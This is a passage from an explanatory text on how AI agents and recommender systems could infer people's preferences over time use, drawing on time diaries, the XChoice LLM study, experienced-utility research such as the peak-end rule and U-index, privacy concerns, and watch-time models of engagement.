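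Some researchers add questions about activities that a one-day diary would usually miss. UKRI's *Collecting New Time Use Resources (CNTUR)* describes a British project that planned to ask how often people exercise or go to cultural events over a longer period. The answers are somewhat less accurate than diary entries, since people have to remember and estimate.

For a preference model, the most serious omission in time diaries is whether the person chose to spend the hour that way. A nurse who wanted an extra shift and one who couldn't refuse it have the same diary entry. Diaries also don't show how much of a thirty-minute lunch was necessary and how much was leisure in DeSerpa's sense.

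### Hours spent and the value of another hour

Even when people choose all their hours freely, the time they spend on an activity doesn't measure how much they would value more of it. Suppose someone has four free hours. Television gives pleasure at a rate of 5 units an hour at first, and the rate falls by 1 with each hour of watching. The piano starts at 10 units an hour, and its rate falls by 8 with each hour of playing. By Gossen's rule, the best plan is three hours of television and one of piano, when both give 2 units an hour. The person's time diary would show three times as much television as piano, yet a little more time on either would be worth the same. The hour of piano gave 6 units of pleasure, while an hour of television gave 3.5 on average.

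If the same person has a baby and is left with only one free hour, the best plan becomes 20 minutes of television and 40 of piano, with the last minute of each yielding about 4.7 units an hour. The person's tastes haven't changed, but a designer who infers tastes from shares of time would see television fall from 75% to 33% and conclude that the person had grown fonder of music. The designer might also infer from the drop in leisure time that leisure mattered less to the person, even though another free hour is now worth more than twice as much as before.

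In real time diaries, too, spending less time on something doesn't necessarily mean valuing it less. Employed Americans living with a child under 6 have 3.2 hours of leisure a day, compared with 4.5 for those without children at home. Some of these parents may care less about leisure, but most would probably pay more for an extra hour of it than people without children at home would.

### Fitting a model to 4,307 days

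XChoice, the framework built on logarithmic utility, shows what happens when someone does read tastes from shares of time. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, took one diary day from each of 4,307 working people in the American Time Use Survey and divided its 1,440 minutes into work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. They assumed that each person i chooses the hours h_ij for each activity j to maximize

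$$U_i = \sum_j (\theta_j^\top X_i)\,\ln h_{ij}$$

X_i is a list of the person's characteristics, such as age, earnings and whether they live with a spouse, and θ_j says how much each characteristic counts towards activity j. The term in brackets is then a score for the activity. The best plan gives each activity a share of the day equal to its share of the total score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\theta_j^\top X_i}{\sum_k \theta_k^\top X_i}$$

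If someone's scores are 2 for work, 2 for leisure, 5 for sleep and washing, and 3 for other activities, they add up to 12, so each point is worth two hours of a 24-hour day. The predicted day then has 4 hours of work, 4 of leisure, 10 of sleep and washing, and 6 of other activities. Qi and colleagues looked for the weights θ that bring these predicted shares closest to those in the diaries.

They then gave five language models the same people's characteristics and asked each model how it would divide up a typical day. They fitted the formula to each model's answers to get a second set of weights. A model's gap is the average difference between its weights and the human weights.

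Qi and colleagues set all the weights for "other" to zero as a reference point. The published formula would then give "other" no time, but people spent 349 minutes a day on it. Exponentiating each score first, as in a standard logit model, produces roughly realistic days from the published weights, so the program probably did that.

The gaps range from 0.094 for Claude 3.7 to 0.189 for Qwen 2.5. But 42% of the total gap comes from two of the ten characteristics, being Pacific Islander and being Native American, which apply to only about 8 and 34 people in the sample. Qi and colleagues left both out of their main charts because the estimates are unstable, but kept them in the averages. The last column below shows the gaps without them, recalculated from the published weights.

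| Model | Gap as published | Gap without the two smallest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.189 | 0.095 |

Claude 3.7 is still closest to the human weights, but Qwen 2.5 moves from last to third. Qwen's earlier poor result came almost entirely from 42 people. The ranking matters little now because all five models date from 2024 or early 2025 and their developers have since replaced them.

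The models' errors about larger groups are more informative. In the diaries, married people spend relatively less time on work, leisure and sleep, and more on "other" activities, which presumably include much of the housework and childcare. The weight of marriage on work is −0.236 in the diaries, which means about 21% less work for each minute of "other". In GPT-4o's answers it is +0.046, or about 5% more. The weight for Black respondents on leisure is +0.164 in the diaries but negative in all five models' answers. The models' answers also varied too little from person to person and clustered at round numbers of hours.

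Qi and colleagues tried to correct these errors by giving two of the models relevant passages from academic papers. For married people, the similarity between GPT-4o's weights and the human ones rose from 0.28 to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, but DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.70 to about zero.

Some of the mismatch may arise because the human "day" in this study is probably half weekend, whereas a model asked for a typical day would naturally describe a workday. The survey deliberately conducts half its interviews about Saturdays and Sundays, and analysts are supposed to weight the days to correct for this. Going by the bureau's 2025 figures for employed people, average work time would be around 320 minutes with proper weighting and around 255 without it. People in the XChoice sample worked an average of 247 minutes, which is close to the unweighted figure.

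Other researchers have also used language models to simulate how people spend their days. *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares model-generated travel diaries with a real household survey, and reports mixed results against conventional statistical models fitted to that survey. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), which uses a survey on disaster preparedness, demographic facts were enough to predict answers about routine time use. Adding more personal information didn't measurably improve those predictions, though it helped with other questions. If age, job and family predict someone's routine that well, the routine may reflect their obligations more than their particular wants.

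### Why a perfect match could still be bad advice

A newer model that reproduced everyone's diary exactly would be valuable for forecasting traffic or electricity use. But an assistant that used it to arrange its users' weeks would give women 2.7 times as much housework as men, because American women average 49 minutes a day and men 18. This would turn an existing division of labour into a recommendation. Qi and colleagues warn against this use, calling their measures "descriptive rather than prescriptive."

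The language models had to choose a day that would "maximize overall happiness," but their scores depended on how closely that day matched what people had actually done. A model that found a happier way to spend the day than most Americans do would have scored worse. The test makes sense only if people already spend their days as well as they can, and the gym members' behavior suggests that they often don't.

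Because XChoice uses logarithmic utility, it also can't separate taste from technology. And because it assumes that everyone can freely divide up all 1,440 minutes of the day, it attributes the effects of contracts, school hours and sick relatives to taste. A designer could reduce this problem by fixing the hours a person can't change and fitting the model to the rest, but the diary doesn't show which hours are fixed.

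### The privacy cost of a complete record

A personal agent could collect far better data than any survey because it could record years of a person's life instead of a single day. A full record might resemble the online diary in UKRI's *Time-Use Resources for National Statistics (TURNS)*, which divides the day into ten-minute episodes and records the activity, how enjoyable it was, the place, the company and any device in use. A year of this diary would have more than 52,000 episodes.

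Survey organisations take some care to protect people's privacy, even when a diary covers only a single day. Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey generally don't ask where people were, or with whom, during personal care. Respondents can leave out anything they consider too private, and the bureau removes identifying information before it publishes the data. Researchers have to register for access to the Multinational Time Use Study, whose most detailed files identify people only by age and sex.

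These protections would be hard to copy in an agent. Its records have to be linked to its user, and it can't help with a medical appointment left out of them. Removing the name from a long record might not do much to hide the person's identity, since few people leave the same street at 6:10 every morning and arrive at the same hospital at 6:50. A year of entries could reveal someone's religion, illnesses and friendships, and when their home is empty. The entries also record who the person was with, and those people never agreed to be included.

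The activity framing raises a privacy problem that the goods framing largely avoids, because the data needed to make it accurate are among the most intrusive a company can hold. Purchase records are sensitive too, but they have gaps that a time diary is designed to fill. A designer should at least ask how much of the record a given decision needs. An agent deciding whether to offer help with the washing up needs a rough idea of how much the user dislikes it and what their time is worth, but it doesn't need a record of where they spend their evenings.

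### Asking instead

A few questions can replace much of this surveillance, and some reveal what observation can't. Asking "Would you rather work fewer hours for less pay?" helps distinguish the two nurses. Asking "What would you do with another free evening?" brings up activities the person never has time for, which can't appear in a diary. Users can also decline a question more easily than they can refuse background tracking.

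The gym study shows the limits of asking people to predict their own behavior, because an agent that believed the members' forecasts would have bought the wrong contract. Questions about the recent past are probably safer, though memory is unreliable too. An agent could ask how many times the user went last month, or buy a ten-visit pass and see how long it lasts.

The predicted 9.5 visits are still worth knowing. An agent with only the attendance record would see someone who exercises about once a week and seems content with that. An agent that also knew the prediction could ask what got in the way. If the gym is too crowded after work, the agent might look for a free hour in the morning.

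## Measuring how time feels as it is spent

A gym's swipe records show when a member came in, but not how the workout felt. Someone who went once in March may have hated it, or may have loved it and had no other free evening. An AI agent deciding whether to suggest a morning session needs to know which. Because choices alone don't show this, some economists and psychologists score an hour by how it feels to the person at the time.

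Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, separate two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is close to what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock when the toast comes out. The patient forgets the shock and has no preference between the toasters the next morning. A preference model fitted to the patient's choices would predict them very well and would rate the two toasters as equally good.

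Economists had mostly ignored experienced utility, arguing that it can't be measured and that rational people's choices reveal it anyway. Kahneman and colleagues reject both arguments. They think pleasure and pain are about as measurable as the loudness of a noise, which is also subjective. They also present evidence that people with normal memories make a milder version of the patient's mistake.

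### What memory leaves out

In one experiment, people watched short films, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some unpleasant (an amputation), in versions lasting about 45 seconds or two minutes. They moved a slider to record how they felt from moment to moment. Their later ratings closely followed the average of their feelings at the most intense moment and in the final moments, a pattern called the peak-end rule. After the researchers accounted for that average, the film's length made almost no difference to the ratings, which is called duration neglect.

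Patients having a colonoscopy in Toronto showed the same pattern. They reported their pain every minute during procedures that averaged 23 minutes but varied widely in length. The correlation between a procedure's length and how bad the patient later judged it to be was 0.03.

Duration neglect can lead people to choose more pain. In another experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter slowly warmed the water to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. In a repeat with 37 new people, 65% chose the longer trial, and a version with unpleasant noises had a similar result. But when people compare written descriptions of the two trials side by side, they nearly always pick the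 shorter one. An assistant could therefore help by stating how long each option lasts.

### Two afternoons

To say that memory gets something wrong, Kahneman and colleagues needed a standard to compare it with. They call theirs total utility, and it adds up feeling over time:

$$\text{total utility} = \int_0^T v\big(u(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here u(t) is the person's rating of how they feel at time t, where zero means neither good nor bad, and T is how long the experience lasts. The function v turns a rating into a value, with v(0) = 0.

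Suppose someone walks for four hours on Saturday afternoon. On Sunday afternoon they go to a two-hour concert and then spend two hours tidying the flat, which feels neutral. If v leaves the ratings unchanged, the two afternoons score as follows.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Sum | Peak-end average of the outing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Concert, then tidying | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 8 |

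The walk gave more pleasure in total, but the person will remember the concert as better. If they replaced the first half-hour of tidying with a stroll home, rated 4, Sunday's total would rise to 16. But if they remembered the stroll as part of the outing, the peak-end average would fall to 6, and they would remember the outing less fondly even though the afternoon had been more pleasant.

Reviews, star ratings and repeat bookings come after the event, so a system that learns from them learns mainly from memory. It would recommend concerts to this person, which might still be good advice, because remembering is also an experience. If the person spends ten minutes on each of five later evenings recalling the concert, at a rating of 6, that adds 5 units and brings the concert to 19. Total utility can include these moments only if someone measures them.

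The sums also rest on the assumptions that neutral time adds nothing, that improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part of an afternoon with a better part improves the afternoon, whatever comes before or after. The last assumption seems to fail for activities, since a strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that it can still hold for feelings, because the rating of the walk already includes the effect of the tennis. A preference model therefore can't add the same fixed score for walking to every plan.

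Adding up the raw ratings also assumes that a step from 4 to 5 means as much as a step from 7 to 8. Suppose v squares each rating, so that intense pleasures count for more. The walk then scores 82 and the concert 100, which reverses the ranking even though the person's ratings are the same. Someone therefore has to establish how much each step on the scale counts before a system can add the ratings.

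The memory experiments used passive participants and short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout. Applying the peak-end rule to a four-hour walk goes well beyond this evidence. Kahneman and colleagues also limit their theory to cases where a separate value judgment has determined that feelings are the right standard.

### Rebuilding yesterday

The most direct way to measure feelings is experience sampling, in which a device prompts people several times a day to record what they are doing and how they feel. This avoids most memory errors, but it is expensive, interrupts people and rarely catches brief or uncommon activities. *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) presented a cheaper substitute, the Day Reconstruction Method.

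Participants divide the previous day into episodes and give each a short name to help them remember it. They then record when each episode happened, what they were doing, where they were and who they were with. They also rate twelve feelings, such as "happy" or "impatient", from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The main sample was 909 employed women in Texas, who described an average of 14 episodes of about an hour each.

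Socializing averaged 4.59 for positive feelings and relaxing 4.42, compared with 3.93 for preparing food, 3.86 for looking after children, 3.73 for housework and 3.62 for working. Commuting scored lowest. Tiredness was lowest around noon, as it was in experience-sampling studies, whereas most people would guess that it rises all day. This suggests that the women were recalling the actual day and not just reporting their beliefs about days in general.

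Asking people how much they enjoy an activity in general gives different answers from asking them to reconstruct their day. When 252 similar women were asked the general question about 13 activities, childcare ranked second, but it ranked ninth in the reconstructed days. Socializing after work rose from seventh to first. A parent can enjoy being with their children in general and still have had a terrible time getting them to bed last night.

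The result for childcare doesn't hold up well across surveys, though. In a later national telephone survey of men and women, childcare ranked fourth of 14 activities for happiness. *National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) suggests that the results may differ because people on the telephone thought more about the activity in general, or because the samples differed. A designer shouldn't conclude from the Texas figures that parents would be happier with less childcare.

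Krueger and Stone also tested recall directly by having 168 workers in New York State report their feelings in real time and again a day later. The correlation for happiness was 0.41 across the 105 moments that both methods covered, and 0.75 for each person's average happiness. An agent that asks about yesterday can therefore learn roughly how its user's days go, but will often be wrong about how the user felt during a particular quarter of an hour.

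### The share of time that is unpleasant

Krueger and colleagues proposed National Time Accounting to do for time what national accounts do for income. It records how people in a population spend their hours and how those hours feel to them. Unlike most of economics, it doesn't assume that people spend their time well. Loewenstein's *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile*, a commentary on the proposal, counts this as an advantage over gross national product.

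Their main measure, the U-index, is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if its strongest negative feeling is stronger than its strongest positive one. For person i,

$$U_i = \frac{\sum_j I_{ij}\,h_{ij}}{\sum_j h_{ij}}$$

where h_ij is the length of episode j, and I_ij is 1 if the episode is unpleasant and 0 otherwise. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and feels more stressed than happy for three of them has a U-index of about 19%.

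For the telephone survey, Gallup interviewed 3,982 Americans in the summer of 2006, with a response rate of 37%. Each person described the previous day and then rated six feelings during three randomly chosen quarter-hours. The second column below compares each person's activities with one another, which removes differences between people.

| Activity | U-index | U-index, comparing within each person |
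|---|---|---|
| Sports and exercise | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| Eating and drinking | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Socializing | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Childcare | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Watching television | 18.1% | 15.7% |
| Preparing food and cleaning up | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| Housework | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Working | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Education | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| *All activities* | 18.6% | 18.6% |

Exercise looks less impressive in the second column because people who exercise also tend to feel better during the rest of the day. A system that used the first column would overestimate how much exercise would help someone who avoids it.

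In the same data, people aged 25 to 64 spent 20.4% of their time on weekdays in an unpleasant state, compared with 16.1% for people over 65. Krueger and colleagues calculated that 58% of that gap comes from differences in activities, mainly the younger group's longer hours of work. The rest comes at least partly from feeling differently during the same activities, which a better schedule wouldn't change.

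### The government's version

The American Time Use Survey later adopted the same approach. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Well-Being Module Microdata Files*, interviewers asked the extra questions about feelings in 2010, 2012, 2013 and from March to December 2021. These are the feelings that Ray and colleagues compared with people's wish to have a robot do their chores. More recent modules have covered job flexibility and leave, so the 2021 figures are the latest. The bureau also reports an error in how it selected activities in 2010, 2012 and part of 2013.

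The 2021 module covered 6,902 people and 20,461 episodes. Respondents rated happiness, pain, sadness, stress, tiredness and meaningfulness from 0 to 6 for three randomly selected activities. They also placed their lives as a whole on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

*COVID-19 and Subjective Well-Being in the United States* (Song, 2025) compares these answers with those from 2013. Among people aged 15 to 44, average happiness fell from 4.35 to 4.18 and stress rose from 1.45 to 1.70. After adjusting for personal characteristics and health, Song found that happiness fell by 0.12. Adjusting also for what people were doing, when, where and with whom reduced the fall to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and eliminated the rise in stress. Younger people's days seem to have felt worse largely because what they did and whom they were with had changed.

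In 2021, people aged 45 and over rated their lives higher on the ladder, at 7.49 compared with 7.21. But with health and time use held constant, they reported more pain and sadness during their activities. A system would have rated them better or worse off depending on which question it used.

Folk and Dunn, in *Everything Is Better Together*, analysed 105,766 episodes from all four waves and found that people rated every common activity as more enjoyable with others than alone. Some of this may be because people seek company when they are already in a good mood. Still, an activity model that records "reading" or "eating" but not who else was there omits a factor associated with large differences in how the time feels.

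### Thinking about a car and driving one

Most purchases require buyers to predict how they will feel. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices*, asked students how they would feel while driving a BMW, a Honda Accord or a Ford Escort. The students expected to feel better in the more expensive cars. Owners seem to confirm this, since drivers of luxury cars report generally feeling much better at the wheel than drivers of economy cars do.

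Reports of specific journeys give a different result. Krueger and colleagues describe a study by Schwarz, Kahneman and Xu that compared drivers' feelings with the market value of their cars. Drivers felt better in luxury cars on journeys they described as driving for fun, but these made up only 2% of the total. On the other 98%, such as trips to work or the shops, the type of car was unrelated to how they felt, probably because they were thinking about something else, such as a meeting.

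Schwarz and Xu also explain why owners don't discover this. Feelings are fleeting, so people later infer how a drive felt from their general beliefs about cars. They used the same beliefs to predict the feeling and choose the car, so their memory matches their prediction and they conclude that they chose well. A shopping agent that asks "Are you enjoying the car?" would get the same false confirmation. It would do better to ask about a specific recent drive, such as "How did you feel on the way to work this morning?"

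These studies didn't assign cars at random, so owners of expensive cars may differ in ways that hide an effect or create the appearance of one. A luxury car may also be safer or more reliable, and measuring how drivers feel wouldn't capture those benefits. Research on other goods gives the attention explanation some support. In a survey of 810 women in Columbus, Ohio, those with larger or more expensive homes felt no better while at home. But in the telephone survey, people watching a television larger than 25 inches reported less stress and a slightly better mood. This fits the explanation because viewers look at the screen, although Krueger and colleagues warn against making too much of it.

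This mistake is an instance of the focusing illusion, in which people judging how much something affects their lives think about it far more than they will while living with it. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) found that students in the Midwest and southern California were equally satisfied with their lives, but students asked to judge someone like themselves expected Californians to be more satisfied.

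In the 2004 Texas data, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues found that household income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with how the day felt. They argue that a question about life as a whole reminds the rich that they are rich. People under time pressure at work, which is hard to ignore, enjoyed their working hours much less, with an average of 2.88 instead of 3.96. But income may matter more to how a day feels than the Texas correlation suggests. In the telephone survey, people in households earning under $30,000 spent 22.5% of their time in an unpleasant state, compared with 15.7% for those earning over $100,000.

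The activity framing alone doesn't prevent the focusing illusion. A designer who listed "driving a BMW to work" as an activity but scored it by asking people to imagine it would get the same answers the students gave. The framing helps only if the scores come from actual drives.

### When people choose something else

Critics of experienced utility argue that people often aren't trying to feel as good as possible. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) tested this with hypothetical choices, such as one between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only six. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being.

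Respondents usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, but there were systematic exceptions. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices that respondents' predictions of their own well-being did not. Bad prediction can't explain these exceptions, because the respondents themselves expected to be less happy with the option they chose. A defender of experienced utility could still reply that the choices were hypothetical. The philosopher's experience machine, which would supply any feelings a person wanted, raises the same objection to experienced utility in an extreme form.

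This gives a preference model a way to tell a mistake from a different goal. The car buyer expects to feel better and doesn't, so pointing out the error may be welcome. Someone who takes the $140,000 job to support their parents, expecting to be tired and less happy, hasn't made that error. A system that compared only people's choices with their later feelings would find the same gap in both cases, so it also needs to record what each person expected.

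A happiness score leaves out how meaningful an activity feels, so ratings of meaning add information. The figures below, calculated from Song's estimates for people aged 15 to 44, compare other activities with socializing, relaxing and leisure, which the survey treats as one category. They control for the person's characteristics, where they were, who they were with and the time of day.

| Activity | Happiness, compared with leisure | Meaning, compared with leisure |
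|---|---|---|
| Volunteering | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Caring for household members | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Household activities | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Work | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Education | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| Shopping | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Education has the lowest score for happiness but scores higher than leisure for meaning. FlowingData's *Where We Find Meaning in the Everyday* ranks 33 activities by meaning in 2021, with caring for children and religious practice near the top and relaxing second from last. A scheduler that maximized happiness would tend to replace homework with television. Maximizing meaning instead might leave its user no time to rest.

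In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues reply to critics that they never meant the U-index to cover every aspect of well-being. A designer can add a second score for meaning to the model, but can't tell from the ratings how many points of happiness a point of meaning is worth. The user has to supply that weighting, which may differ between a Sunday afternoon and the week before an exam.

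### Adaptation and different scales

People adapt to many changes, good and bad. Krueger and colleagues cite a study in which life satisfaction fell after the onset of a moderate disability but fully recovered within two years, although recovery from severe disabilities was incomplete. Another study found no significant difference in average mood between kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people. A model that scored only mood would assign little value to helping someone avoid kidney failure, which is surely wrong. People care about being able to travel and to live longer, even if their mood would be just as good without those things.

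Adaptation is less of a problem for choosing activities. People adapt partly because they stop paying attention to what is no longer new, as the car's owner does. They also replace one activity with another, as when someone who can no longer play football takes up chess. Krueger and colleagues therefore expect that permanently moving hours from unpleasant activities to pleasant ones would make a lasting difference. That is plausible, but surveys of a single day can't confirm it. An agent could check by asking someone about the same activity again after six months.

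Comparing ratings between people is harder, because one person's 4 may be another's 6. The U-index avoids some of this difficulty because it depends only on which feeling was strongest within an episode, so someone who uses only the middle of the scale gets the same result as someone who uses all of it. The U-index is also less sensitive to question order. In the telephone survey, average happiness was 4.35 when interviewers asked about it first and 3.99 when they asked about it last, but the order had no significant effect on the U-index.

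The index gains this robustness by ignoring intensity. An hour of mild irritation counts the same as an hour of agony, so an agent that minimized the U-index would put its user through one hour of agony to spare them two hours of irritation. An agent with a single user could use the full ratings instead, since it only needs that person to use the scale consistently. But a system that divides something among several users, such as the drivers on the fast and slow roads, has to make comparisons between them.

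### From ratings to recommendations

The delegation rule depends on how much a person enjoys or dislikes an hour in itself, which can't be learned from prices or diaries. Experience ratings can supply much of this information. They can at least rank a user's chores by how pleasant they are. One way to convert the ratings to dollars is to use the pay a worker would give up for a more pleasant job. Suppose a worker would accept $6 an hour less for a job that feels one point better. If cooking feels 1.5 points better than cleaning, an hour of cooking is worth $9 more to that worker in itself than an hour of cleaning. Krueger and colleagues describe this kind of calculation but avoid using it because it assumes that people choose jobs rationally, an assumption that measuring experience was supposed to make unnecessary.

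An average rating also doesn't measure the value of one more hour of an activity. *What Does A Good Day Look Like* used the 2013 and 2021 surveys to examine which days people rated as better than typical. Socializing was among the activities most strongly linked to a good day, but more than two hours of it brought no further improvement. Work made no difference up to six hours, and beyond that the chance of a good day dropped sharply. An agent using only the averages would keep adding dinners with friends and cutting work, even for someone who already socialized a lot and worked little.

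The averages also come from people who had some choice about what they did. The Christian Post's *Adults happiest when spending time with kids* reports that, in the 2021 data, adults aged 25 to 50 gave the highest rating for meaning to 56% of their activity time with children present and 37% of their time with other people. The Institute for Family Studies, which did the analysis, cautions that this doesn't prove people who chose not to have children would feel the same. An assistant can use such averages as a first guess about a new user, but should drop them quickly once the user's own ratings disagree.

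Some hours are worthwhile mainly for what comes later. Students spend nearly a third of their study time in an unpleasant state, so a system that used only momentary feelings would advise many of them to drop out. In principle, total utility includes the better years that a degree may bring, but nobody can rate those years in advance. The gym member may be in the same position. If the member rates workouts as unpleasant but still wants to go twice a week to protect a weak back, the agent shouldn't cancel the membership because of those ratings, though it could use them to find a class that hurts less.

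## How recommenders and assistants count the user's time

Almost all products record how long people use them, but few ask how that time felt. Designers use the recorded time in three ways. On a video site, they may treat an hour of watching as a sign that the user values the videos. In a shopping app, they may treat the user's time as a limit that recommendations have to fit within. In an assistant, they may treat the minute a user spends answering its question as a drawback of asking. The same amount of time can therefore raise a score in one product and lower it in another.

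The activity framing describes wants as ways of spending time, but it doesn't favour products that take up a lot of time, because those hours have other uses. Suppose a free hour is worth $20 to a user. An hour of videos with a direct value of $12 leaves the user $8 worse off than closing the app. A five-minute video on fixing a dripping tap takes $1.67 worth of time and saves an $80 visit from a plumber. A system that maximized time spent would score the hour of videos twelve times as high as the tap video.

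### Watch time as a training target

To train on watch time, a platform records what it showed each person and how many minutes they watched, then adjusts a model until its predictions come close to those minutes. The platform then ranks new videos by predicted minutes, usually combined with other predictions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes two such systems. In 2021, TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

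Misleading titles inflate watch time less than they inflate clicks, because misled viewers leave within seconds. Someone who keeps watching gives up other uses of the time, so by Gossen's rule each minute should be worth at least as much to them as the next best alternative. But that reasoning only works if people deliberately choose how to spend each minute. Even then, watch time shows that they preferred the video to the alternatives, not by how much. A ten-minute video that someone loved scores lower by watch time than a forty-minute one that played while they ironed.

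### Two models with a time budget

In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested their method, SlateQ, on simulated users with limited time. SlateQ chooses a slate, meaning a set of items shown together, by estimating how each item will affect the rest of the user's visit. Each simulated user starts with 200 units of time. Watching an item takes 4 units, and looking at a slate without clicking anything takes half a unit. A satisfying item restores part of its 4 units, and a disappointing one uses extra. The visit ends when the user's time runs out.

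The table shows what their formula implies if every item has the same quality and the user always clicks on something.

| Quality of the items | Budget used per item | Items watched | Time spent watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7.2 | 28 | 112 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 243 | 972 |

This budget behaves more like patience than like the fixed 168 hours in a week, because a user who likes the items spends almost five times the original allowance. The extra time must come from other activities, perhaps sleep. The simulation assigns no value to what the user would otherwise have done, so a longer visit always counts as a success.

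With a realistic mixture of items, the gains were much smaller. Random recommendations produced 159.2 units of engagement per visit, a recommender that considered only the user's immediate response produced 166.3, and the best version of SlateQ produced 174.6. SlateQ also chose better items, raising their average quality from −0.59 under random recommendation to −0.31. It could do this partly by changing what users liked, since watching an item tends to shift a simulated user's interest in its topic. Ie and colleagues also found higher engagement in a live test on YouTube. The work is seven years old and doesn't show how YouTube ranks videos today.

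Chakrabarty and Pal (2025), in *Time-Constrained Recommendations*, apply a stricter budget to online shopping. They count the seconds a shopper needs to assess an item before deciding whether to click. Choosing items for the slate then resembles the knapsack problem, in which a hiker packs the most valuable set of things that a bag can hold:

$$\text{maximize } \; \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_n x_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_1 x_1 + \cdots + c_n x_n \le u$$

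Here x_i is 1 if the slate includes item i and 0 otherwise, β_i is the probability that the shopper picks item i after passing over the earlier ones, c_i is the time needed to assess item i, and u is the shopper's time budget.

Suppose a shopper has 60 seconds. One complicated camera takes 50 seconds to assess, and there is a 50% chance that the shopper will click on it. Three simpler cameras take 20 seconds each, with chances of 30%, 25% and 20%. A recommender that ranks by relevance shows the complicated camera first, which leaves no time to assess another. Showing the three simpler ones instead raises the chance of at least one click to 58%.

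A click may still be a poor result for the shopper, who might have been happiest with the complicated camera. The budget also leaves out the time spent after the click, so a three-minute clip and a three-hour film use the same amount of it if their descriptions take equally long to read.

Chakrabarty and Pal tested the idea in a simulation based on shopping data from Alibaba, but drew the assessment times at random instead of measuring them. Planning ahead fitted more items into the time budget. Click rates mostly didn't change significantly, though they did rise for small and medium budgets. The published update rule deducts an item's assessment time from the budget only when the user clicks on it. Rejecting items therefore uses no time in the simulation, although it takes up much of a real shopper's time.

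### When longer visits are worse

Neither budget helps a platform tell whether a user is glad to have stayed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a platform that wants to make users happy but observes only how long they stay. They model the user as two selves. The impulsive self sometimes goes straight on to the next item. When it doesn't, the considered self decides whether to leave. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may take over.

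Each item is worth v̄ on average to the considered self, until that self has had enough. The next item always costs W, the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self carries on regardless with probability p. If the user visits, the expected net value S and the expected number of items T are

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

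The first term in each formula covers the items the considered self wanted. The second covers the items the user then watches on impulse, which add no value and each subtract W. If S would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose an item is worth 3, the alternative is worth 1, and q is 0.9, so the considered self wants ten items on average.

| Probability p of carrying on regardless | Items watched | Net value to the user |
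|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its feed harder to put down, visits get longer and the user gets less out of them, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only how hard the feed is to put down, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with a net value of zero.

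A platform can't detect this from the length of visits. In the third row, the user watches 19 items for a net value of 11. If p were zero and q were about 0.947, the user would also watch 19 items, but the net value would be 38. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two kinds of content to potato chips and salad. A host who refills an empty bowl does guests a favour only if it contained salad. Much real content has some of both qualities, because a change that makes videos harder to stop watching may also make them more enjoyable. The user's net value then rises with the length of visits up to a point and falls after that.

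This is already an activity model because W is the value of the user's time. Whether the same feed is good for someone can therefore change from day to day. If an exam the next day raises W from 1 to 2, the net value of the visit in the third row falls from 11 to −8. A score for the videos alone could not reflect this change, because the videos are the same.

The model assumes that the considered self's wishes are what the person really wants, but someone who meant to look at one wedding photo and looked at sixty may be glad they did. The considered self also has to forecast the impulsive self correctly, and the gym members predicted twice as many visits as they made.

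### How much use people would rather avoid

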